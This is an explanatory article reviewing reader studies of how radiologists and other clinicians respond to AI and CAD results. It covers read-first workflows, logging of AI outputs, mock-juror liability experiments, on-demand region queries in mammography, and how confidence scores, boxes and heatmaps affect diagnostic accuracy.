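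Under an older American rule described in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to interpret a digital mammogram before they see the CAD marks. They must not disregard a finding of their own because CAD left it unmarked, so CAD can give them a reason to add a finding but not to remove one.

The reader study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues gives a rough idea of such a rule's effect. If the radiologists had kept all their flags from the unaided read and added the 16 cancers they caught only with AI, they would have found 323 of the 379 cancers (85%) instead of 284 (75%). But they would also have kept all their earlier false alarms and lost the AI's help in clearing about 70 more healthy women. False alarms matter more in real screening, where cancer is far rarer than in that test set.

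A log is useful mainly because it lets the hospital count revisions and compare them with the eventual diagnoses, though it does not stop anyone from making a harmful revision. In an editorial that Hall summarises, the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases, because software updates can change how well it performs. A log would add a running check on how the AI's errors affect the people using it. It would also guard against hindsight, since a radiologist who has just seen the AI's mark may sincerely believe she had already noticed the spot.

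None of these options guarantees a thorough search. A hurried reader can enter "normal" after two seconds just to reveal the AI result. In another of Kunar's experiments, observers gave a first answer and then chose whether to see CAD, and she excluded one who gave 82.5% of responses in under a fifth of a second. Recording response times would expose such rushing, but not a reader who spends the usual time on an image while paying less attention to it.

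### When radiologists know that the AI result stays on file

A record can also influence the decision, because it shows later readers that the clinician disagreed with the AI. Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues tested this in a reader study published in 2023.

Six radiologists with 1 to 14 years of experience read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. Half of the patients had lung cancer. For each X-ray, the radiologists decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw a supposed AI result, "Normal" or "Abnormal", in the corner of the image while deciding, and the experimenter read it aloud. The researchers had invented these results and made them wrong on 12 X-rays, labeling 4 cancer cases normal and 8 healthy cases abnormal.

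In one session, the radiologists believed the AI results would stay in the patient's file, and in another, they believed the results would be deleted. The order of these two sessions varied between radiologists. In the last session, they again believed the results would stay on file, but a box also outlined the suspicious area whenever the AI called an X-ray abnormal. The team excluded one radiologist who had partly guessed the experiment's purpose, and analysed data from the other five.

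| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Kept on file, no box | Deleted, no box | Kept on file, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed (4 cases) | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| False alarms (8 cases) | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results did great harm in every condition. Deleting the results reduced false alarms from 86.0% to 80.5%, a statistically significant drop. Missed cancers also seemed to fall, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Bernstein's team concluded that radiologists are less willing to contradict an AI when the disagreement will be on record, presumably because agreeing feels safer if the patient later sues.

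The evidence for this is thin. Five radiologists reading eight X-rays make 40 decisions per condition, so the drop in false alarms amounts to about two decisions. Even if the effect is real, it explains only a small part of the harm. Wrong results raised false alarms by about 35 percentage points when they stayed on file, and by 5 to 6 points less when the radiologists believed that no record would survive. But the radiologists knew that no real patient could sue them, so a permanent record may have a stronger influence in a hospital.

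The box reduced missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7%, although by the final session the radiologists were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time. No session combined a box with deleted results.

When the AI was right, the radiologists did better in all three AI sessions than without AI. However, a hospital that deletes its AI results cannot count harmful revisions. A hospital could instead store the results outside the patient's file for quality checks, but a reader study cannot show whether a court could still demand them.

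### What jurors blame radiologists for

Radiologists have some reason to fear a recorded disagreement. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Bernstein's team asked people to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Participants were more likely to side with the patient when an AI had found the bleed. When the AI had missed it too, they sided with the patient half the time. That fell to a third when they were told the AI's false omission rate, the share of its "normal" results that are wrong.

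In March 2026, the team published an experiment on whether the reading order matters to jurors. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that there were nearly 300 mock jurors. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes the jurors' case, in which an AI correctly flagged a CT scan as abnormal but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received the blood thinner t-PA, suffered irreversible brain damage and sued. The only difference between the accounts given to the two groups of jurors was whether the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI result, or twice, first without the AI and then with it. All the jurors then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient.

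Jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient when the clinician had done only a single read, according to Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. This is a relative increase. For example, a rise from 40% to nearly 60% would be an increase of almost 50%.

The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, and the patient suffered the same injury. The experiment therefore measures only blame and can't show whether reading twice prevents errors. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein expects reading twice to take longer and to lower the risk of liability when a radiologist misses something, but he says the effect of different workflows on accuracy needs more research.

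The jurors also accepted as fact that the radiologist had read the scan twice. In a real trial the radiologist would have to prove it, which would be difficult if the first read was only mental and much easier if it was logged. But a log could also help the patient's lawyers by showing that a radiologist entered the correct diagnosis and then replaced it with the AI's wrong one. The 2026 experiment did not include that case, so it is unclear whether jurors would be as forgiving.

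Blame can still affect accuracy indirectly. If radiologists expect jurors to punish them for contradicting an AI that turns out to be right, they have a reason to agree with it when they are unsure. Whether agreeing protects or harms patients depends on whether the AI is right.

### Telling physicians who is responsible

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested more directly whether responsibility changes diagnoses. They randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians in China to four groups and analysed results from the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the national medical licensing examination. The physicians entered a diagnosis and their confidence in it, then saw a diagnosis and explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-5.2). If the two diagnoses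 differed, they could revise their own.

One group of physicians read that they had full responsibility, another read that they shared it equally with the AI's developers, and a control group read nothing about how responsibility was divided. The "dynamic" group saw reminders about responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed.

| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
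|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Full responsibility made almost no difference to accuracy. This counts against the common view that clinicians will check an AI properly if they remain fully liable for its errors. The group with equal responsibility was less accurate, which could be due to chance, but its confidence also matched its accuracy poorly, and that was probably not due to chance. The dynamic group did significantly better than all the others on both measures.

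The gaps in the last column are probably average confidence minus average accuracy. If so, the physicians with equal responsibility were about 88% confident on average but right only half of the time. The control and dynamic groups were about equally confident, at 74% and 76%, so the dynamic group's smaller gap would come almost entirely from its more accurate diagnoses.

The groups' first diagnoses were similarly accurate, so the differences arose after the physicians saw the AI's answer. Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups changed their diagnoses at about the same rate, and more often than those in the other two groups. But the dynamic group ended with about two more correct diagnoses out of ten than the equal group, so its physicians seem to have been much better at choosing which diagnoses to change.

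That effect is surprisingly large for a few sentences on a screen, and with 24 physicians per group it needs replication. Liu and Wu report each group's overall accuracy without separating cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, so the dynamic reminders may have prevented harmful revisions, encouraged helpful ones, or both. The physicians also faced no real liability, and Liu and Wu warn that clinicians might stop noticing such reminders over time.

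To copy the dynamic reminders, a hospital would need at least a logged first read, because the software detects disagreements by comparing two recorded answers. The reminders would not catch errors that the physician and the AI share. In the experiment, a physician whose diagnosis matched the AI's went straight to the next case, even if both were wrong.

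## AI results shown only when the reader asks

On-demand AI hides its results until the reader asks for them, which she may never do, whereas a read-first workflow eventually shows her every result. Researchers in the Netherlands developed the on-demand design for mammography because of two weaknesses in ordinary prompts, the marks that CAD automatically places on an image.

One weakness of CAD is its number of false marks. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of CAD's marks. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, CAD marked at least one spot in 64% of 1,176 screening cases. Women with marked mammograms tended to be recalled more often, even when they were healthy. CAD probably did not cause all of those recalls, since the same odd-looking tissue can lead to both a mark by the software and a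 recall by the reader.

The other weakness is that prompts are aimed at spots the radiologist hasn't noticed. According to *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (Samulski and colleagues, 2010), many missed cancers are spots that she noticed but judged harmless. In those cases, she needs a second opinion on the spot.

### How a region query works

Karssemeijer, Hupse and colleagues, in *An interactive computer aided decision support system for detection of masses*, describe a screening workstation that shows AI results only on request. In the version that Samulski and colleagues tested, computer-aided detection (CAD) analyses the mammograms in advance and hides its marks. The radiologist searches as usual and clicks on any region that looks suspicious. If CAD has marked that region, the workstation shows a score and an outline coloured from yellow (low suspicion)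 to red (high). Otherwise it shows nothing. Marks elsewhere stay hidden, and no button reveals them all at once.

The designer still has to choose a threshold for storing a mark. It can be lower than the threshold for ordinary prompts because readers will never see many of the marks. Samulski and colleagues allowed an average of two false marks per normal image, whereas hospitals often set prompts for masses to produce about one false mark in every two images.

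### A false mark and an overlooked cancer

Suppose CAD marks two spots on a woman's mammograms. One is harmless overlapping tissue in the left breast, and the other is a small cancer in the right breast that the radiologist has not noticed.

With ordinary prompts, the reader sees both marks. She has to examine the overlapping tissue and decide whether to dismiss that mark, which takes time and could lead to an unnecessary recall. The mark on the cancer gives her a second chance to find it, but she may miss it again if she has learned from years of false marks to dismiss them quickly.

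With on-demand CAD, the reader sees each mark only if she clicks on that spot. If the overlapping tissue looks normal to her, she doesn't see the false alarm. The cancer also looks normal to her, so she misses it even though the software marked it.

The outcome changes if she has noticed a spot and is unsure about it:

| Spot on the mammogram | Ordinary prompts | On-demand CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, looks normal to her, CAD marks it | She sees a false alarm | The false alarm stays hidden |
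| Harmless, looks suspicious to her, CAD marks it | She sees a false alarm | She clicks, and the mark seems to confirm her suspicion |
| Cancer she never noticed, CAD marks it | She gets a second chance | The mark stays hidden |
| Cancer she noticed but doubts, CAD marks it | The mark supports recall | She clicks, and the mark supports recall |
| Cancer she noticed but doubts, CAD misses it | She sees no mark | She clicks, and the lack of a mark may reassure her |

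On-demand CAD therefore removes only the false alarms that the reader would have found unconvincing anyway. She still sees false marks on tissue that already worries her, and they may influence her more because she asked for them.

In the click-to-query CAD experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues, the untrained observers typically uncovered about 10 of the 200 false marks and accepted 68% of those. In the team's earlier experiment with ordinary prompts, observers typically looked at 48 false marks and accepted 14%. If both percentages refer to marks that people looked at, observers accepted about seven false marks in each experiment. Yet false alarms rose with ordinary prompts but not with click-to-query CAD, perhaps because observers who clicked on a spot would often have reported it anyway.

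Observers also took the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing was there. They typically made around 100 queries that returned no mark, and reported a finding in only about 3% of those places. Not reporting one was nearly always correct, because CAD had missed only four targets. But when CAD does miss a cancer, the same habit could lead a reader to drop a correct suspicion.

### Two reader studies with mammograms

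Samulski and colleagues asked four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists with some skill in reading mammograms to interpret 120 cases, with and without on-demand CAD. Forty of the women had a cancer that the original screening had missed.

Readers marked each finding and scored its suspiciousness from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a woman as recalled if any of her findings scored above a given cut-off. For each reader, they averaged the share of cancers marked in the right place across all cut-offs at which the reader would recall no more than 10% of the healthy women.

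They also calculated how well readers would have done if a formula had combined each reader's score for a finding with CAD's score for the same spot.

| Cancers located | Without CAD | On-demand CAD | Scores combined by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| Non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| All readers | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

The overall gain of almost ten percentage points was statistically significant, but most of it came from the non-radiologists. Three of the four radiologists improved, and the fourth fell from 30.2% to 25.7%, whereas the formula would have raised that radiologist to 37.0%. With so few radiologists, the averages are imprecise, but they suggest that the radiologists did not use all the useful information CAD gave them. The radiologists took only about three seconds longer per case.

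Hiding marks until the reader asks does not guarantee that the reader sees fewer false ones. Readers left half of the 546 false marks hidden, but the researchers had set such a low threshold that readers still saw about one per image, roughly twice as many as ordinary prompts often show.

On average, readers also left 5 of the 41 correct marks hidden on cancers that they did not report. The radiologist who clicked most saw 406 false marks and left 3 such correct marks hidden, while the one who clicked least saw 150 and left 8 hidden. Readers in effect set their own trade-off between false alarms and overlooked cancers, probably without knowing it.

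The experiment had no session with ordinary prompts. *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) added that comparison. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 mammography examinations, 80 of which showed cancer, once with ordinary prompts and once with on-demand CAD. In the session with ordinary prompts, readers recorded their findings before and after the prompts appeared, and the earlier findings served as the unaided read.

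The researchers plotted the share of cancers located against the share of healthy women recalled, and measured the area under the curve up to a recall rate of 20%. This partial area was 0.57 for unaided reads and 0.62 with on-demand CAD, a statistically significant difference. Ordinary prompts did not change it. The researchers must have rescaled the area, because its unscaled value could not exceed 0.2. If they divided it by its width, readers located an average of 57% of cancers unaided and 62% with on-demand CAD, or about 4 more of the 80.

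Hiding the marks may not explain all of this advantage. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* reports that the ordinary prompts were plain outlines, whereas clicking on a region also revealed a suspiciousness score. The news story also gives the readers' sensitivity as 84% with prompts and 91% on demand. These figures look more like the software's own sensitivity at two thresholds, since they correspond to exactly 67 and 73 of the 80 cancers and far exceed the readers' averages. If so, on-demand CAD could also show readers more correct marks. Readers may also have done slightly worse than usual in the unaided reads because they knew that marks would follow.

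Hupse and colleagues did not separate cases where CAD was right from cases where it was wrong. On-demand CAD may have made correct marks more persuasive, wrong marks less harmful, or both. The lack of change with ordinary prompts could likewise reflect helpful and harmful revisions that cancelled out.

On-demand CAD also did better than ordinary prompts in a smaller study, *Computer-aided detection* (Samulski, Snoeren and colleagues, 2011). Six non-radiologists read 223 chest X-rays, and the advantage was significant at low false-positive rates.

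### Wrong marks when cancers are rare

Cancer was present in 40% of the examinations that Hupse's readers saw, compared with well under 1% in ordinary screening. People miss more targets when targets are rare. Kunar cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which observers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. One explanation is that people who rarely find anything give up searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before they report a target.

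CAD's misses may do more harm when targets are rare. Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, tested this with a simplified search task. According to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*, 30 students looked for a letter T among shapes such as the letter L, with and without automatic marks. They were less likely to find a T that CAD had left unmarked, and this effect was larger when 10% of images contained a T than when 50% did. Drew and colleagues suggest that people who expect CAD to mark the targets demand more evidence for anything unmarked.

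In a second experiment, 31 other students saw CAD's result only after they had selected a region. This time, CAD's misses did not make students more likely to miss a T, and CAD gave them a small but significant benefit when targets were rare. That supports on-demand CAD, but each experiment compared one display with no CAD, and neither tested both displays on the same group of students.

Kunar made that comparison with mammograms. In her first experiment, 19 students with no medical training judged 1,000 mammograms with automatic marks and 1,000 with on-demand CAD. Each set included 100 mammograms with a cancer. CAD marked 60 of these cancers correctly, marked the wrong part of the breast for 20, and left 20 unmarked. It also marked a quarter of the healthy mammograms.

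On-demand CAD worked differently here than on the Dutch workstation. Students first answered "present" or "absent", then chose whether to check with CAD. If they did, CAD showed any marks it had made, anywhere on the mammogram. In this version, a reader who checks with CAD can be shown a cancer she never noticed.

Kunar's second experiment, the read-first comparison described earlier, dropped the choice: students always saw any mark after their first answer.

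| | Automatic vs on demand | Automatic vs always after search |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers missed | 26% vs 32% | 29% vs 21% |
| Missed despite a correct mark | Fewer with automatic display | 6% vs 11% |
| Missed when the mark was elsewhere | No clear difference | Fewer after search |
| Missed when there was no mark | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| False alarms | 30% vs 17% | No clear difference |

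The averages in the second experiment allow a rough estimate of how often students missed cancers that CAD had marked in the wrong place or not marked at all. If the averages weight the three kinds of cancer case equally, students missed about 41% of these cancers when marks appeared automatically and 26% when marks appeared after their first answer. If the averages weight every cancer equally, the figures are about 64% and 36%. Either way, students missed far more cancers when CAD was wrong than when it was right, with either display.

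On-demand CAD reduced false alarms by 13 percentage points but increased missed cancers by 6 points. If those differences held in a screening programme with five or six cancers per thousand women, readers using on-demand CAD would miss about one more cancer and raise nearly 400 fewer false alarms for every 3,000 women screened. Radiologists raise far fewer false alarms than these students did, so the actual reduction would be much smaller.

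The reduction in false alarms seems to have come from cases where students did not ask to see CAD's output. When they did ask and CAD had falsely marked a healthy mammogram, they raised significantly more false alarms than with automatic display, perhaps because they tended to ask about images that already worried them.

Kunar recommends always showing the marks after search as the default for clinics. But the advantage came from cancers with a misplaced mark, where a student could answer "present" for the wrong reason. Kunar also measured how well students told cancer from healthy tissue, separately from their general readiness to answer "present", and found no overall difference between the two displays in the second experiment. Students were just readier to answer "present" when marks came after search. That should have increased false alarms too, but it did not, which Kunar finds puzzling.

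Kunar also found that students missed fewer cancers when marks always followed their answer than when they had to ask for them (21% against 32%). But the two groups took part in different experiments, and she had encouraged the second group to search properly before answering. In the first experiment, nearly 14% of responses took less than a fifth of a second, too fast for a real search.

### How often readers ask

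Kunar's students asked for CAD on only 34% of mammograms. They asked slightly more often when a cancer was present (40%) than when it was absent (35%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. On-demand help works best if readers ask for it when they are likely to be wrong. Readers who are confident in a wrong answer have no reason to ask, and these students showed little sign of knowing when they were likely to be wrong.

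Readers who seldom ask for AI results lose the benefit of the correct ones. Sabo and Sarno (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Use of Computer-aided Detection Systems*, tested this with simulated images from breast tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that shows the breast in layers. They randomly divided 50 students among five conditions and asked them to find a T among Ls. Students who saw computer-aided detection (CAD) marks automatically had a hit rate 39% higher, on average, and responded almost 17 seconds faster than students in the other conditions. Those who had to activate the marks did no better than students without CAD. With about ten students per condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit from on-demand marks.

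Radiology residents asked for AI results much more often in a study at one of Italy's largest hospitals. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight residents scored the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on 150 chest X-rays: 50 without AI, 50 with a button that revealed the AI's scores, and 50 with those scores always visible. The hospital had built the AI into its radiologists' imaging and reporting software.

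The residents pressed the button to see the AI's scores for 70% of the X-rays in the on-demand set, more often for mild and moderate cases than for the most severe ones. Their scoring errors fell significantly whether the AI's scores were on demand or always visible. Agreement between residents, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.67 without AI to 0.79 with the button and 0.81 with the scores always visible, though some of that agreement may simply reflect several residents following the same AI.

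Several differences could explain why the residents asked twice as often as Kunar's students. The residents had to give six separate scores per X-ray, and the AI had outperformed the average radiologist in earlier tests. Kunar's students read a thousand mammograms in one session of about two hours, and had to answer again if they asked for CAD. How often readers ask therefore probably depends on the task and the software as well as the person. A hospital that installs on-demand AI should record how often each reader uses it, because the AI can't correct a reader's mistakes if the reader doesn't consult it.

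The button in Savardi's study revealed the whole AI result, so the study does not show how well region queries work in current products. Du-Crow and colleagues cite a 2019 mammography study by Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues in which radiologists used newer AI with region queries. Their sensitivity rose from 83% without AI to 86% with it, but the software also gave each examination an overall score, which may account for some or all of the gain.

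### Students in place of radiologists

The studies of on-demand CAD that used a realistic number of healthy images mostly relied on students because few radiologists have time to take part, according to Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*. Cancer appears in fewer than 1% of British screening mammograms, so an experiment with a realistic prevalence needs thousands of images to include enough cancers. When one team slipped mammograms with known cancers into a clinic's normal workload, it took six months to collect results for 50 of them.

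The argument for testing students is that experts and novices have the same visual system, with the same limits on attention. The Dutch study gives this some support, because the non-radiologists and radiologists located almost the same share of cancers without CAD. But on-demand CAD helped the non-radiologists three times as much as the radiologists, so the size of an effect in students is a poor guide to its size in radiologists. It is also uncertain whether rarity affects radiologists as strongly as students. Kunar, Watson and colleagues cite one clinical study in which readers missed more cancers when cancers were rare, and others in which prevalence made little difference.

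Students may be a particularly poor substitute for radiologists in tests of region queries, because the reader has to know where to click. A radiologist knows what normal breast tissue looks like and where cancers tend to appear. Du-Crow's observers could not use such knowledge, because the computer-generated images lacked the structure of a real breast. They located 65.7% of targets with on-demand CAD and 67.3% without it. The researchers suggest that observers could not query targets they had not seen.

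Students also have less reason than radiologists to ask for help. They know that missing a target harms nobody, whereas a radiologist may ask out of concern for the patient or fear of a lawsuit. But radiologists may also be too busy to ask. The 34% uptake therefore shows that people may leave help unused, but it doesn't predict how often radiologists would.

### Showing the remaining marks at the end

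Samulski and colleagues propose that, once the reader has finished, the workstation use ordinary prompts to show the most suspicious marks she had not uncovered. This would give her a second chance to find cancers she never noticed, while keeping the benefit of region queries during her search.

Showing all the remaining marks would bring back the problem that on-demand CAD was meant to solve. In the Dutch study, readers left an average of 274 false marks hidden, along with 5 correct marks on cancers they had not reported, a ratio of about 55 to 1. A third of the women in that study had cancer, but at a prevalence of five or six per thousand, the same rates would give roughly 3,300 false marks for each correct one. The workstation would have to show only the highest-scoring marks, which would leave out some of the overlooked cancers.

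## Scores, confidence levels and explanations on the screen

The screen can also show the score that ranks an AI's marks beside the marks themselves. A clinician who can see how sure the AI is, or what its answer is based on, might be quicker to question a doubtful result. For this reason, Bani (2026) recommends calibrated probabilities over yes/no prompts in *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* also encourages confidence measures, but adds that measuring their effect on pathologists in training would need a dedicated long-term study.

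### What a screen can show

| Display | Example | What the clinician can check |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no flag | "Abnormal" | Whether it fits her overall impression |
| Category | BI-RADS 4 | Whether the lesion's features fit the category |
| Probability | 84% chance of cancer | Whether it is close to her own estimate |
| Box | An outline on the upper right lung | Whether anything inside it looks abnormal |
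| Heatmap | Red along the edge of a mass | Whether the coloured area matters for the diagnosis |
| Similar past case | Another patient's X-ray with a known diagnosis | Whether the two images really look alike |

A flag discards the most information, but readers respond to it anyway, as the jump in acceptance at the veterinary AI's threshold showed.

A percentage on the screen is ambiguous if it could be either the probability of disease or the AI's confidence in its answer. A 4% chance of cancer is the same output as 96% confidence in "benign", but a hurried reader could mistake the 4% for low confidence.

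Boxes, heatmaps and similar displays are usually called explanations. That term is too strong for heatmaps, which show where the AI's answer came from but not why, as AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* points out.

### Calibration

A confidence level is calibrated if the AI is right as often as the number implies. Of 100 results shown with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. Many scores are not calibrated in this way. According to the same article, an output of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer.

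An experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues shows that an uncalibrated score can mislead. Forty-three untrained observers used on-demand CAD, and in one condition each image also had a score from 1 to 10 for how likely it was to contain a cluster of calcium specks. The team gave 34 images a score of 10, and 28 of them (82%) had a cluster. But only 3 of the 9 images with a score of 9 (33%) had one, and only 2 of the 8 with a score of 8 (25%). On images that scored above 7, observers raised over a third more false alarms than they did without the scores. They did not find significantly more clusters, even on images that scored 10.

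Poor calibration is common in real systems too. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites 2017 work by Guo and colleagues showing that modern neural networks are often wrong when their confidence is high. An AI can also become poorly calibrated when it is used at a new hospital. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used an AI that had done well on test images from the same collection as its training data. It was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations from an Australian hospital. Confidence percentages that were accurate for the first set of images would probably be far too high for the second.

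### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose an AI is right on 850 of 1,000 cases. If it showed 85% confidence every time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the number would not help clinicians spot the 150 errors. A more useful AI might show 95% confidence on 600 cases and 70% on the other 400. If those levels are calibrated, it makes 30 errors among the 600 and 120 among the 400, so four in five errors are in the cases marked 70%.

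Suppose a reader is right and the AI wrong on 100 of the cases, and the reader is wrong and the AI right on 120. With no confidence level on the screen, she makes a helpful revision in 40% of the 120 cases and a harmful revision in 30% of the 100. With confidence levels, those rates rise to 50% and 40% when the displayed confidence is 95%, and fall to 25% and 15% when it is 70%.

| Confidence display | Helpful revisions | Harmful revisions | Net gain |
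|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 30 | 18 |
| Equally high for right and wrong answers | 48 | 30 | 18 |
| Lower when wrong, reader's errors spread evenly | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Lower when wrong, reader's errors mostly on cases where the AI is unsure | 40 | 20 | 20 |

In the second row, the AI shows 95% confidence on three-fifths of its right answers and three-fifths of its wrong ones. The reader becomes more trusting on some cases and warier on others, and the effects cancel out. The display protects the reader only if the AI shows lower confidence when it is wrong, as in the last two rows.

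The last row is probably the most realistic, because cases that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too. In that row, the AI's advice is shown with 70% confidence for two-thirds of the reader's correctable errors, and she rejects much of the advice that would have corrected them. The display still prevents ten harmful revisions, but also eight helpful ones.

### A confident error

Even a well-calibrated AI makes some errors with high confidence, and displaying that confidence makes the reader more likely to accept them. In the example, the AI shows 95% confidence in 20 of the 100 cases where it could mislead the reader. She gives up a correct answer in 8 of those 20 cases, compared with 6 without a confidence level.

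She need not be careless to do so. Say she thinks a small mass has a 70% chance of being cancer, and the AI shows a 5% chance. If she treats the AI's number as calibrated, independent evidence and considers cancer and no cancer equally likely to begin with, she can combine the two opinions by multiplying their odds:

**Combined odds of cancer = (0.70 / 0.30) × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.12**

That is a probability of about 11%, low enough that she might drop her suspicion. If the AI had shown 30% instead, the combined odds would be 1, or a 50% chance, and she would still want a biopsy. If the mass is cancer, both AI scores are misleadingly low, but only the more confident one could lead her to forgo the biopsy.

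In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) asked 302 people, most of them dermatologists or dermatology residents, to choose among seven diagnoses for skin images, first alone and then with AI. Seeing the AI's probability for each diagnosis raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. They changed their answers more often when the AI gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than the one they had first chosen.

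The researchers then took images the AI had diagnosed correctly and swapped the probabilities so that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis had the highest one. Among the 155 raters in this part of the experiment, a median accuracy gain of 9.5 percentage points became a median loss of 6.3. This was a severe test because the wrong diagnoses received the high probabilities that had belonged to the correct ones. Both experts and beginners lost accuracy.

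Real errors may come with more warning. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* examined how doctors used AI to look for early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. The AI's output was unstable in 45.8% of the cases where its wrong advice led examiners to abandon a correct decision. Showing that instability might have made some of these examiners more cautious, but the study did not test this. The output gave no such warning in the remaining cases.

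Some people follow the AI even when they can see its uncertainty. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with an uncertainty score next to each AI prediction. When the prediction was wrong, they agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers then added an explanation of what had made the AI uncertain. The display was meant to encourage caution, but for wrong predictions with low uncertainty, the explanation sometimes increased the experts' confidence in the AI because it matched their own doubts about the image. Five people are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

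### How readers respond to numbers

Readers respond to confidence scores even when the scores are meaningless. In another experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues, every on-demand mark came with a score from 1 to 100. The team gave false marks random scores from the same distribution as the true marks' scores, so a high score was no evidence that a mark was true. Observers were still more likely to accept a false mark if its score was high. They accepted true marks more often than false ones at every score, so they were not relying on the score alone.

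Low confidence scores may influence clinicians more than high ones. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, found that low AI confidence made participants agree with the AI less and take longer over their diagnoses. High confidence did not significantly increase agreement, but it was associated with a very small drop in diagnostic performance. The AI was right about 80% of the time. If most of its low-confidence answers were correct, the extra caution would have slowed diagnosis and led participants to reject some good advice.

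Showing the AI's certainty seems to affect radiologists' diagnoses more than showing a heatmap. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* found that a heatmap alone did not make radiologists more accurate on suspicious breast lesions, but a heatmap shown with the AI's certainty raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. The AI's certainty was also the strongest influence on whether radiologists changed a diagnosis.

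In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents read reports of 15 invented breast cases. Each report included an estimated cancer risk as a percentage and a sentence interpreting it. Wrong estimates differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points.

| Correct management decisions | Right estimate | Wrong estimate |
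|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Early-stage residents, cancers only | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| Advanced residents, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The early-stage residents often followed the wrong estimates despite having some doubts. Their median confidence in these estimates was 3 out of 5, compared with 1 for the advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging. The residents read the findings as text, so spotting a contradiction took less skill than it would on a real mammogram. Because each percentage came with an interpretation, the experiment cannot show whether a number misleads people more than a plain category does.

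### Boxes and similar cases on chest X-rays

In 2022, a team led from Johns Hopkins University compared two kinds of explanation in a randomised experiment. The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who each diagnosed eight chest X-rays. After looking at each X-ray, they saw a diagnosis from a supposed AI, which they could accept, edit or reject. These diagnoses were right for six of the X-rays and wrong for two.

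Some participants saw boxes around the areas that supposedly supported the diagnosis, and others saw another patient's X-ray showing a typical case of the suggested condition. The overall figures below combine all the answers in each group.

| | Boxes | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Accuracy overall | 75.7% | 70.7% |
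| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes made correct advice more useful, while the small difference between the two kinds of explanation on wrong advice could easily be due to chance. This is probably because physicians accepted the AI's diagnosis faster when it came with a box, whether it was right or wrong. The box thus encouraged them to accept the answer more than it helped them check it. Boxes were still the better display here because the AI was right three times out of four, but neither kind of explanation did much to protect people from its errors.

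The screen also showed a confidence level between 65% and 94%, which the researchers chose at random. Confidence levels were therefore just as high for wrong advice as for correct advice, as in the second row of the worked example, and could not help anyone find the errors. When the advice was correct, boxes helped the non-radiologists only at high confidence and the radiologists only at low confidence. However, the researchers drew tighter boxes for higher confidence, so this pattern may be due to the tightness of the boxes as much as the number. Every participant saw some kind of explanation, so it is unclear whether either kind is better than none.

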